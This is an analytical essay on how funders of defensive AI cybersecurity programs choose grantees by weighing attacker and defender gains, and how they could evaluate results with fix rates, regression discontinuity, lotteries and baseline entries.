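The difference probably comes from how much control a funder keeps over what it provides. Anthropic can revoke a customer's access later, but a foundation can't recall a paper it funded once the paper is published. When an AI company chooses a recipient, it also decides who gets the tool, so its selection criteria and its conditions overlap. For example, OpenAI approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, so its selection consists almost entirely of the identity check.

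The criteria are mostly about whether a project will work. Two of Foresight Institute's five criteria address this directly: feasibility, with milestones expected in one to three years, and the team's ability to do the work. The other three are the effect on existential risk from AI, fit with the program, and whether a risky idea could have large benefits. ARIA (2024) asks for concept papers of at most three pages so that reviewers can judge "the feasibility and relevance" of a project before anyone writes a full proposal. A team with a good vulnerability scanner could do well on all of these criteria without mentioning attackers.

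The scoring of DARPA's final favored patches over proofs of vulnerability to save developers' time, so it is not an example of explicit offense-defense reasoning. If the organizers had also weighed attackers' gains, they might have given no points for a proof without a patch, since an intruder can use such a proof too.

### Exceptions among the criteria

ARIA's machine-learning call came closest to judging misuse risk for each applicant. ARIA made governance and security a main criterion, so a team with a weak plan for preventing leaks could have lost to a less talented one. ARIA canceled the competition, so it is not known how it would have weighed security against talent.

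IFP's exception is the counterfactual, since every pitch has to explain why market forces won't solve the problem fast enough, in 200 to 400 words that also cover the problem and the solution. Foresight Institute's newer call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, is similar in that it concentrates on areas Foresight considers "largely neglected", but Foresight makes that judgment about areas, while IFP asks about each idea.

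The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which pays for AI safety work, does check each project for possible harm. As it explains in *Our grantmaking process*, one of its grantmakers studies each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

If the threshold is 2.5 and three managers score an application +4, +4 and +1, the average is 3 and the project is funded. If the third manager instead expects serious harm and gives it −2, the average falls to 2 and the project is not funded. DARPA's proposal weights had no equivalent of a negative score, so a dangerous proposal could not rank below a merely useless one.

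The fund worries mainly about grants that speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. Its examples don't include helping hackers, but a security funder could use the same procedure to assess that risk.

### The case for judging only the field

The value of a project can be written as

expected net benefit = p × (D − A),

where p is the chance that the project works, D is what defenders would gain if it did, and A is what attackers would gain. Both gains are relative to what would happen without the grant.

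If A is close to zero for every project in a field and D varies little, ranking projects by p gives nearly the same order as ranking them by net benefit. Reviewers can then concentrate on feasibility, which they know most about. ARIA's cybersecurity call fits these conditions fairly well, because a proof that a login program is correct is of little use to an attacker.

Reviewers may also be bad at estimating A. ARIA asks its outside experts to assess only the technical parts of a proposal. A specialist in programming languages can tell whether a proof method will work on a large program, but may not know how quickly criminals would adopt a new tool. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, even the direction of the effect depends on how many flaws each side already finds. If reviewers' guesses about A vary more than A itself varies across projects, including them in the score would make the selection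 worse.

Asking for this information can also create a risk. OpenAI tells applicants for Daybreak credits not to submit vulnerabilities or sensitive security details, though reviewers would often need them to judge the danger. A funder can handle such material under nondisclosure agreements, which DARPA's judges signed, but it then has another set of secrets to protect.

The offense-defense balance of each grant also depends on what else the funder supports, because an attacker who can already download one good scanner gains less from a second one. ARIA's program director can see this effect because they choose the portfolio as a whole, unlike a reviewer who reads only one proposal.

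### The case for judging each project

Projects in the same field can still differ greatly in whom they help. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, 42-b3yond-6ug earned nearly as many points as Team Atlanta for proving that flaws existed, but Team Atlanta earned 12 times as many for patches. Based on those scores, the two systems would be about equally useful to an attacker, but Team Atlanta's would be much more useful to a maintainer.

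The example is weaker than it looks because 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a software bug. Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect an outage or a choice of strategy instead of a lack of ability. Excluding that team and Lacrosse, whose system barely ran, the other five teams earned between 1.1 (Shellphish) and 2.1 (Team Atlanta) patch points per discovery point, while their total scores differed almost threefold. Their overall performance therefore varied more than their mix of discovery and repair, which somewhat favors judging by feasibility.

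But the finalists don't represent the range of proposals a funder sees. All seven came through a semifinal in which teams earned credit for repairing a flaw only if they had proved the flaw themselves, so some of the 35 eliminated teams may have been much better at repair than at discovery. Ordinary computer security proposals would vary even more, from pure attack tools to tools that only install updates.

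A reviewer could have seen some of the differences between the systems in their designs, before they were scored. Team Atlanta built eight patching agents that used different methods. 42-b3yond-6ug built one and ran it in 16 configurations, and its system didn't run a project's own tests before submitting a patch. Reviewers can see how much of a system is devoted to repair without forecasting how criminals will behave.

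Judging each project is therefore most worthwhile in fields like vulnerability discovery, where A is large and varies widely. Even there, a funder could ask reviewers to flag only the projects that would help attackers a lot and defenders little, then discuss those separately, instead of scoring every proposal precisely. This takes less foresight than a ranking, and it would catch the proposals where a mistake would do the most harm.

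### What the documents cannot show

A funder can consider attackers carefully without publishing anything about it. ARIA's reviewers score every criterion, but their overall scores are not sums or averages, and no outside reviewer can advance or reject a proposal. The program director could drop a project at the internal selection meeting because it would help hackers, and the published criteria would not show that reason. A dangerous proposal might also fail the earlier national security check before reaching the reviewers.

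Funders may also publish offense-defense reasoning that did not influence their choices. A funder might choose a field because its staff know the researchers, then add a paragraph about attackers to persuade donors or a legislature. The "stated" cells in the table therefore show only that a funder published the argument, not that it changed a decision.

If a funder rejected ten proposals for dangerous tools, its award list would be the same as if no one had submitted them. Scores and rejected applications would help show the reasoning behind the awards, but funders rarely release them. DARPA said it did not intend to disclose submissions to outsiders. Foresight gets too many applications to give most applicants personal feedback, so many of those it rejects don't know why either.

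Dalrymple's interview about canceling ARIA's £18 million award is a rare public account of how a funder reached a decision. The deciding factor was progress in general AI models, which the call for proposals had mentioned only as part of the last of five technical questions. The four selection criteria gave readers little reason to expect this factor to decide the outcome.

### What the two approaches would fund

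Suppose a funder has money for two of the four invented proposals below. The last column applies the formula p × (D − A).

| Proposal | Chance of success | Defenders' gain | Attackers' gain | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner that only finds flaws | 80% | 10 | 12 | −1.6 |
| Scanner that also writes tested patches | 60% | 12 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Tool that helps hospitals install updates | 50% | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
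| Login software with a machine-checked proof | 20% | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |

A funder who selects by feasibility pays for the two scanners, while one who selects by defensive benefit pays for the login software and the scanner that writes patches. Over many grants, selecting by feasibility would produce more finished tools, including some that help attackers more than defenders. Selecting by defensive benefit would produce more failures, because some of the safest projects are also the hardest. A funder using this method would also treat the simple scanner's high chance of success as a drawback, because a harmful project's expected damage rises with its chance of working.

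Both portfolios include the scanner that writes patches, so an outsider can infer the selection method from only one of the two grants in each. Even that grant is hard to interpret without the rejected proposals. If the login team had never applied, a funder looking for defensive benefit would have chosen the hospital tool, and an outsider might have mistaken this for a preference for easy projects.

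Real award lists are even harder to interpret. Most of ARIA's theory grants are for abstract mathematics that attackers could not use directly, so either method could have produced them. Of the four past projects that Foresight describes in its security call, only the hacking exercises for language models have an obvious use in attacks. The list doesn't show whether Foresight weighed that danger and accepted it or never considered it.

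The projects that funders ask for are a little more informative. Foresight Institute puts AI tools for finding vulnerabilities first on its list. IFP's examples of cyber defense are secure computing clusters for AI, tamper-proof hardware, hardened robots, and training material for AI that does formal verification. None of these searches existing software for flaws. Selecting projects by defensive benefit would produce a list much like IFP's, but so would IFP's market test, which would exclude many vulnerability scanners because companies already sell them.

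TheDAO Security Fund best illustrates why funders' motives shouldn't be inferred from their portfolios. None of its four cells contains an offense-defense comparison, yet SEAL 911, whose work is of almost no use to attackers, won the most in its 2026 round. Donors presumably valued the help without needing to consider the offense-defense balance.

### Is "defensive" the right category?

*Beyond Defensive Technology* questions the category that these programs share. It defines a defensive technology as one that preserves the status quo by securing it against change, warning of change, or restoring it afterward. A fire sprinkler qualifies, even though most fires aren't set by an attacker. By this definition, whether a defensive technology is good depends on whether the status quo is good. Defense can also change how its owner behaves. For example, a country with better bunkers may be more willing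 to start a war.

The essay also argues that the category is too narrow for anyone who wants to reduce harm. It suggests funding milder substitutes for weapons, such as tasers in place of guns, and AI systems that help rivals negotiate. A more speculative idea is equipment that stops working if its owner starts an illegitimate war, though the essay acknowledges that few organizations would accept it.

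The objection about the status quo is weak for most of the projects in the table. Governments and their critics both run Linux, for example, so fixing a flaw in it protects both. According to the essay itself, most defensive technologies will probably do more good than harm, since people agree about much of what deserves protection. The objection matters more for tools whose effect depends heavily on who owns them, such as software that predicts unrest.

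The essay's remedy is also close to the reasoning that these funders mostly leave out of their criteria. The remedy would still allow the release of a risky defensive technology in some cases, for example if it protected many people and the wrongdoers who copied it could harm relatively few. This requires comparing the gains on both sides for each technology. Widening the category to include substitutes and negotiation tools would help less, because it gives a fund even fewer grounds for turning a proposal down.

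A reader of the essay proposed a different test, borrowed from military strategy, under which a technology is offensive if it rewards striking first and defensive if it makes retaliation possible. The test works quite well for a secret stock of zero-days, which the owner has reason to use early because they lose their value once someone patches the flaws. It works badly for a hospital facing criminals, because the hospital can't retaliate and the backups that let it reopen the next day don't fit either description.

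*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader alternative in which defense is one of three ways to adapt. The paper describes a chain of events in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defense prevents the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterward. If the threat is terrorists using AI to attack a power grid, avoidance could be an international agreement to prosecute them, defense could be software that finds and patches flaws, and remedy could be backup power for hospitals. Bernardi and colleagues would judge each option by its cost-effectiveness and its effect on beneficial uses of AI.

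Including remedies brings in projects that a search for defensive technology tends to miss. A backup generator doesn't help attackers, and it works however good their AI is. It is equally useful whether defenders or attackers got a new model first. However, remedies can discourage prevention, since a company that expects compensation after an attack may spend less on preventing one.

The framework is less helpful for the projects that are hardest to judge. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how far they spread. That is reasonable for a generator, but a grant for a new vulnerability scanner changes which capabilities exist, so the definition leaves out what attackers gain from it. They nevertheless recommend defensive AI, citing the AI Cyber Challenge, and argue that the best systems could find and fix flaws faster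 than widely available ones can exploit them. This depends on defenders having better tools than attackers, but DARPA required the challenge's finalists to publish theirs. A funder who adopted the framework could skip the comparison of attackers and defenders for generators and emergency drills, but would still need it for any grant that builds new AI.

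## How the results of these programs could be evaluated

To judge a defensive program afterwards, a funder has to determine whether the technology worked, whether defenders adopted it, whether attackers gained from it, and whether something equally good would have arrived without the program. A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, DARPA's finalists built systems that find and repair flaws, but few infrastructure operators use them.

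Each question needs its own indicator, and each has an easier substitute that can mislead.

| Question | Indicator | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Did it work? | Patches that maintainers accept and that close every known route to the flaw | Flaws found |
| Did defenders adopt it? | Time from discovery to a fix on users' machines | Downloads or credits used |
| Did attackers gain? | Attackers' success, time and cost with and without the tool | Known cases of misuse |
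| Would it have arrived anyway? | Months until an equally good tool appears without the funder's money | Tools available on the day of the award |

### What counts as a fix

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much a program's fix rate can depend on which flaws are counted. About five months after the project began, the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's ledger of flaws and counted 202 that maintainers had fixed. That was 0.8% of everything Anthropic's models had found, but about 8% of what maintainers had received, because Anthropic had sent them less than a tenth of the findings. The lower figure mostly reflects how fast people can check reports, while the higher one mostly reflects how fast maintainers can repair code.

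The word "fixed" is also ambiguous. On November 2 the ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Later that month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 629 confirmed patches for the same number of disclosed flaws. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of a fix. An evaluator could report a success rate of 4% or 12%, depending on the count.

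An accurate patch rate can rise while the backlog of unpatched flaws grows. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved Anthropic's figures from May 22, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws, or 6%. By the more generous November count, the share had doubled to 12%, but the number of disclosed flaws without a confirmed patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

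In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust its figures without releasing the details. The ledger partly answers this objection, as VulnCheck's count shows, but outsiders still can't check most of the findings because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

Average repair times can also mislead. Anthropic's two-week average for fixing a serious flaw presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases. A funder would learn more from the share of all reported flaws that have a fix installed on users' machines after 30, 90 and 180 days.

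Changes outside the program can also affect these times. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual period before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with the 30-day deadline starting in January 2027. If maintainers work faster after that, the deadline may be the reason, so a funder shouldn't assume its own patching tool was responsible.

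The number of raw findings is the least informative measure. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

### What attackers gain

A funder could run an experiment to measure how much a tool helps attackers. This would be more direct than studying known cases of misuse, which are a poor guide because criminals rarely explain which tools they used. The funder would hire testers of similar skill, give the tool to a randomly chosen half of them, and ask everyone to break into identical, isolated systems. It would then repeat the test on systems whose defenders had used the tool. The results would cover all four situations: nobody has the tool, only attackers have it, only defenders have it, or both do.

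The testers' time and costs matter as much as their success. In late 2026, US and British agencies warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reported the US cybersecurity agency's view that attackers using them exploit the same flaws with the same techniques as before, but work faster and reach more organizations. Given unlimited time, testers might break into the same systems with or without such a framework. An experiment that recorded only their success would then show no benefit from using it.

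Grantees can also help attackers through what they publish. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A program that produces patches should therefore also count attacks on the flaws it patched, especially those that happen after a fix is released but before most users have installed it.

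### Whether someone else would have found the flaw

When a program finds a flaw, evaluators can ask whether someone else would have found it anyway. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) links Anthropic's shorter deadlines to the growing chance that AI will lead several people to the same flaw.

A funder can estimate the chance that someone else would have found the same flaw by counting how many of its grantees' findings other people report independently. Suppose a grantee finds 100 flaws and others report 40 of them within six months. For those 40, the program deserves credit only for the time it saved. Others might not have found the remaining 60 soon, but they would probably have found some of them later, and people stop looking for a flaw once it is fixed, so 40 is a minimum.

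Finding flaws early can be useful even if other people often rediscover them. If an honest researcher can find the same flaw a month later, an attacker may be able to as well, so even a month's lead could prevent a break-in.

### A worked example

The following model combines the four answers, using invented figures. A working tool gives defenders 10 units of benefit a month if all of them adopt it, and it gives attackers 4. A unit could be one serious break-in prevented or caused. If the grant makes the tool available T months earlier and a share s of defenders adopt it, then

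net benefit = T × (10 × s − 4).

| Months brought forward | Defenders who adopt it | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 24 × (10 − 4) | 144 |
| 3 | 100% | 3 × (10 − 4) | 18 |
| 24 | 30% | 24 × (3 − 4) | −24 |
| 3 | 30% | 3 × (3 − 4) | −3 |

The grant does more good than harm only if adoption exceeds 40%. The number of months affects only the size of that net benefit or harm. If adoption stays at 30%, a funder who made a big difference to the tool's arrival did eight times as much harm as one who made a small difference.

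The result of an evaluation also depends on when it is done. Suppose attackers start using the tool immediately and defenders all adopt it 12 months later, and that this delay would have been the same whenever the tool appeared. A grant that brings the tool forward by 24 months eventually produces a net benefit of 144 units. But after the first year, attackers have gained 48 units and defenders have gained nothing, so an evaluator who stopped there would call the program a failure.

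The model treats attackers' gain as fixed, although attackers have fewer targets when more defenders use the tool. It counts no benefit to people who never adopt the tool, although they are safer if a maintainer uses it to repair software they run. It counts every break-in equally, whether the victim is a hospital or a hobby website. It also omits the cost of the grant, the chance that the project fails, and the grant's possible effect on when a rival tool appears. For example, the grant could persuade a company to abandon its own version.

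### Comparing winners with near-winners

A funder can't learn what its money achieved just by comparing the applicants it funded with those it rejected, because it tried to choose the better ones. The small-business prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge raise this problem.

Economists often deal with this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the cutoff with applicants just below it. If 11 firms apply and there is money for two, the firms ranked second and third are probably about equally good, but only one gets a grant. Comparing one such pair is weak evidence because a firm can do well or badly for many reasons. Over hundreds of competitions, those reasons should mostly cancel out, so a sudden jump in results at the cutoff is good evidence that the money made a difference.

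The method works only if nobody can move a favored applicant above the cutoff. It also measures the effect on applicants near the cutoff, so it provides less information about the strongest proposals, which a funder may care about most.

### Howell's study of US energy grants

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used this method on small-business grants from two offices of the Energy Department. The data covered more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing where the cutoff would fall, so they couldn't easily manipulate who ended up above it.

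A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 had large effects:

| Outcome | Increase caused by the grant |
|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them | about 250% |
| Payroll | 29% |
| Employees | 19% |
| Revenue | 15% |
| Average wages | 11% |

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early draft of the research, reports that the grant also raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), reports stronger effects for firms that had more trouble raising money. Repeat winners benefited less, with each previous award reducing the effect on patents by 20%. A funder of defensive technology might therefore get more from funding a new company than one that already relies on government grants.

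The second-stage grants, of up to $1 million, had too few applicants per competition for Howell to use the same method, so she compared winners with losers directly. This tends to exaggerate a grant's benefits because the winners were probably better firms to begin with. Even so, she found no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. The larger grants doubled firms' citation-weighted patents, but the effect per dollar was much smaller than in the first stage.

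The study's main limitation for a defensive funder is that Howell had no data on whether anyone deployed the technology. She also couldn't link a firm's patents or new employees to the project the grant had paid for. A security company could do well on all five measures in the table without making any hospital or water system safer.

### Open and specified topics at the Air Force

A later study, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), examined how a funder should write its call for proposals. The US Air Force had traditionally asked small firms for specific products, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

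In both kinds of competition, three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the available money determined the cutoff. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the program. The researchers followed them for at least 37 months after the last award.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
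|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant program | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital | about 7% | +12 points |
| At least one patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |
| At least one highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it paid about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. It did make a firm more likely to win further grants from the same program, which the Air Force didn't want.

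Open competitions attracted younger firms, so the difference could have come from who applied. Howell and colleagues tested this and found that open awards had positive effects even among firms that had previously applied for conventional ones. They also found that conventional awards increased patenting more when their topics were less specific. They conclude that openness itself helped, probably because firms knew about uses for their technology that the Air Force had not thought of.

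This is a reason for defensive funders to leave room for ideas outside their lists. Foresight's security call, for example, considers such proposals but holds them to a higher standard. But the study measured success by contracts, investment and patents. A contract to supply attack software would count as much as a contract to protect a hospital, so the results don't show that open calls are better for defense. Funders who let applicants choose the technology also have more reason to check how each proposal could help attackers.

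### Lotteries among near-equal proposals

A funder can also run its own experiment by awarding some grants by lottery. Suppose it receives 60 proposals and can afford 20 grants. Reviewers fund the ten best and reject the 20 that are weakest or too useful to attackers. The funder then draws lots to award the other ten grants among the remaining 30. Because only chance decides which of these 30 receive grants, any consistent difference between the winners' and losers' later results probably comes from the funding.

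Unlike a discontinuity design, this method works across the whole middle group and requires no assumptions about the ranking. The funder gives up the chance to pick the better proposals within that group, but loses little if reviewers can't tell which ones they are. In the Air Force program, 81% of applicants had at least one sub-score that overlapped with scores on the other side of the cutoff.

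Administrators may resist choosing projects by lottery. Howell describes them as "typically loath to run experiments" in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for NBER, the US economics institute. Applicants may also resent losing by chance after weeks of work. A funder can reduce that work by drawing lots after a short first proposal, but reviewers then have less information for screening out dangerous projects.

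Programs that give access to AI models can use a lottery to decide when recipients get access rather than whether they do. If OpenAI can train only 100 water companies a month, it could randomly choose which qualified companies go first and compare them with those still waiting. Every qualified company eventually gets access, but the comparison ends when the last one joins, so it can measure only effects that appear quickly.

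### Baseline entries run by organizers

A contest organizer can run existing tools as baselines alongside the teams' entries. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for the AI Cyber Challenge, but only after the contest had ended. Running the baselines during the contest would have given them the same computing budget, deadlines and outages as the finalists. The organizer could also have published the baseline results when it announced the prizes, which might have kept people from crediting the winners with abilities that cheaper tools already had.

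To estimate how far a program brought a technology forward, the organizer can also keep some test problems secret and run the best public tools on them every few months. The date when one of those tools matches the winning system gives a rough value for T in the model.

Team Atlanta's later experiments allow a crude estimate of how far ahead the contest's finalists were in patching. Coding agents from February 2026, about eight months after the scored final began, patched slightly better than any finalist, which suggests a lead of less than eight months. That estimate is probably too low, because the agents were given inputs that triggered the flaws. The newer models may also have seen the finalists' published code during training. Testing on a secret set of problems would prevent that.

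### Which methods suit which programs

Some methods won't work for programs that make few awards. Suppose a grant raises a firm's chance of a good outcome from 10% to 19%, which is how much the energy grants raised the chance of getting venture capital. A simple lottery study would need about 240 funded and 240 unfunded applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. A discontinuity study usually needs more, because it depends mostly on applicants near the cutoff. A program with one £18 million award or seven finalists is far too small for either method.

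| Program | Difficulty | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Seven finalists | Baseline entries, and tracing each real flaw to its fix |
| ARIA's canceled machine-learning award | One planned recipient | Dated forecasts and case tracing |
| ARIA's cybersecurity projects | Eight projects so far | Red-team attacks on both the verified software and an ordinary version |
| Foresight's grants | Perhaps 50 a year, spread over four fields | Lotteries or a discontinuity study, pooled over several years |
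| TheDAO Security Fund | Every eligible project gets something, so there is no simple cutoff | Case tracing |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs | The companies want to admit all qualified defenders | Random order of admission |

In case tracing, an evaluator follows one result from the grant to its effect and looks for other explanations at every step. For a flaw found in DARPA's contest, the evaluator would record who first reported it, whether another tool had already found it, which patch the maintainer used, and when users installed it. OSTIF's review of the contest's real flaws did part of this tracing. Tracing can show that a program did not cause a result, but it can't measure an average effect.

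For ARIA's new projects, the same red team could spend a week attacking the verified SSH component and a week attacking a widely used ordinary version. If it broke into neither, ARIA would know that a week was too short to show a difference. If it broke into only the ordinary one, that would be good evidence that the verified version is more secure, at least against attackers of similar skill.

Researchers could pool results from several rounds or funders. If five funders each followed 100 comparable applicants, researchers could study all 500, but the funders would have to agree in advance on what counts as a fix or as adoption. An average across vulnerability scanners, air filters and messaging apps wouldn't mean much, so it would be better to pool grants within one field, even if that takes several more years.

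Access programs also sometimes have cutoffs that are useful for evaluation. For example, some applicants for Anthropic's Red Team tier need a business registration that is at least a year old. An evaluator could compare firms just over that limit with firms just under it, but only for the few weeks or months until the younger firms qualify.

### Why national attack figures can't settle the question

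In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attacks might have risen even more without the previous year's defensive programs, so the rise doesn't show that those programs failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks would have risen from 1,000 to 2,000 without a program and that the program prevents 200 of them. The agency then records 1,800 attacks, an increase of 80%. It would record the same number if attacks had risen to 1,800 and the program had prevented none.

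Several other causes were changing at the same time. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to attack frameworks, originally built for authorized security tests, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Defenders were changing their behavior too. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, wrote that US policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed partly due to widespread patching of flaws found by AI. A program that speeds up repairs could therefore prevent some break-ins but cause some outages, which a count of attacks would not include.

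Most programs are also far too small to show up in national figures. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in the follow-up phase. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers alone patched more than a thousand in one month that autumn.

The attacks may exploit weaknesses unrelated to those a program repaired. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, nearly all of which organizations could have prevented with good security practice. Johnson describes an AI agent that broke into an Argentine healthcare organization within 90 minutes using SQL injection, an old technique that inserts database commands into a website's input. A contest to repair widely used open-source code probably wouldn't have stopped that attack, even if the contest's systems worked well.

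The number of recorded attacks depends on what defenders notice. The NCSC said current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier. If so, recorded attacks could fall while the real number keeps rising.

Finally, the figures arrive late. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, British officials still said that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The statements may refer to different measures, but an evaluator who relied on the earlier ones could have missed the rise.

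National figures can help a funder choose which field to support. If most attackers use old, known weaknesses, a funder may do more good by helping organizations install updates than by paying for another scanner. To judge a particular program, the funder needs narrower counts, such as the number of attacks on flaws its grantees repaired. It could also compare break-ins at water companies that got an AI model early with break-ins at those still waiting.

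### What to record before making awards

Most of these methods depend on information that is easy to collect before the awards but hard to reconstruct later. In the Air Force study, for example, the researchers had no evaluation scores for 2008 to 2014 because data were accidentally lost in 2016.

A funder should write down its forecasts for each grant, including the chance that the project works, how many defenders will use it, how attackers might use it, and when a similar tool would appear without the grant. A useful forecast has a date and a number, such as a 60% chance that a free tool will match the funded scanner by June 2028. One wrong forecast proves little, but if the funder makes 50 forecasts at 60%, about 30 should come true, and a much lower number would show that the funder tends to be overconfident.

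ARIA asked applicants for its £18 million award to make similar predictions, but it canceled the competition before it could use them to make a choice. Mierczuk and colleagues report starting their patching study with the hypothesis that AI would fail to fix a new vulnerability, or would introduce new ones, more than 30% of the time. A funder could ask for a prediction that specific from each applicant, from its reviewers, and from someone with no stake in the grant.

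A funder should also save each reviewer's separate scores, the final ranking and the cutoff. The Energy Department and the Air Force did this, which made the two studies possible. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's scores would suit the same method if the fund keeps them and has enough applications near its approval threshold. At ARIA, the director's choice doesn't follow a total score, so a discontinuity study would require the director to rank the proposals before learning how many the budget could cover.

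Rejected proposals are as important as successful ones because they provide the comparison group. The funder should keep them and the reasons for rejection, and ask applicants at the start for permission to contact them later. Some of these files would be sensitive, especially proposals that reviewers rejected as too useful to attackers. The Energy Department never made its rankings or the names of losing firms public, but it gave Howell access as an unpaid employee, and she published results without identifying those firms. Other funders could give one or two outside researchers access on similar terms.

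Funders should also set stopping rules before making awards. ARIA's 12-month reviews and Foresight's staged payments already let both funders stop a grant early, but with a stopping rule they would also decide in advance which results would end it. For example, a funder could agree to end a grant for a patching tool if a free alternative repairs at least 90% as many secret test flaws as the funded tool does at the 12-month review, or if fewer than 40% of the intended users plan to adopt the tool. The director could still overrule the rule, but would have to give a written reason that day.
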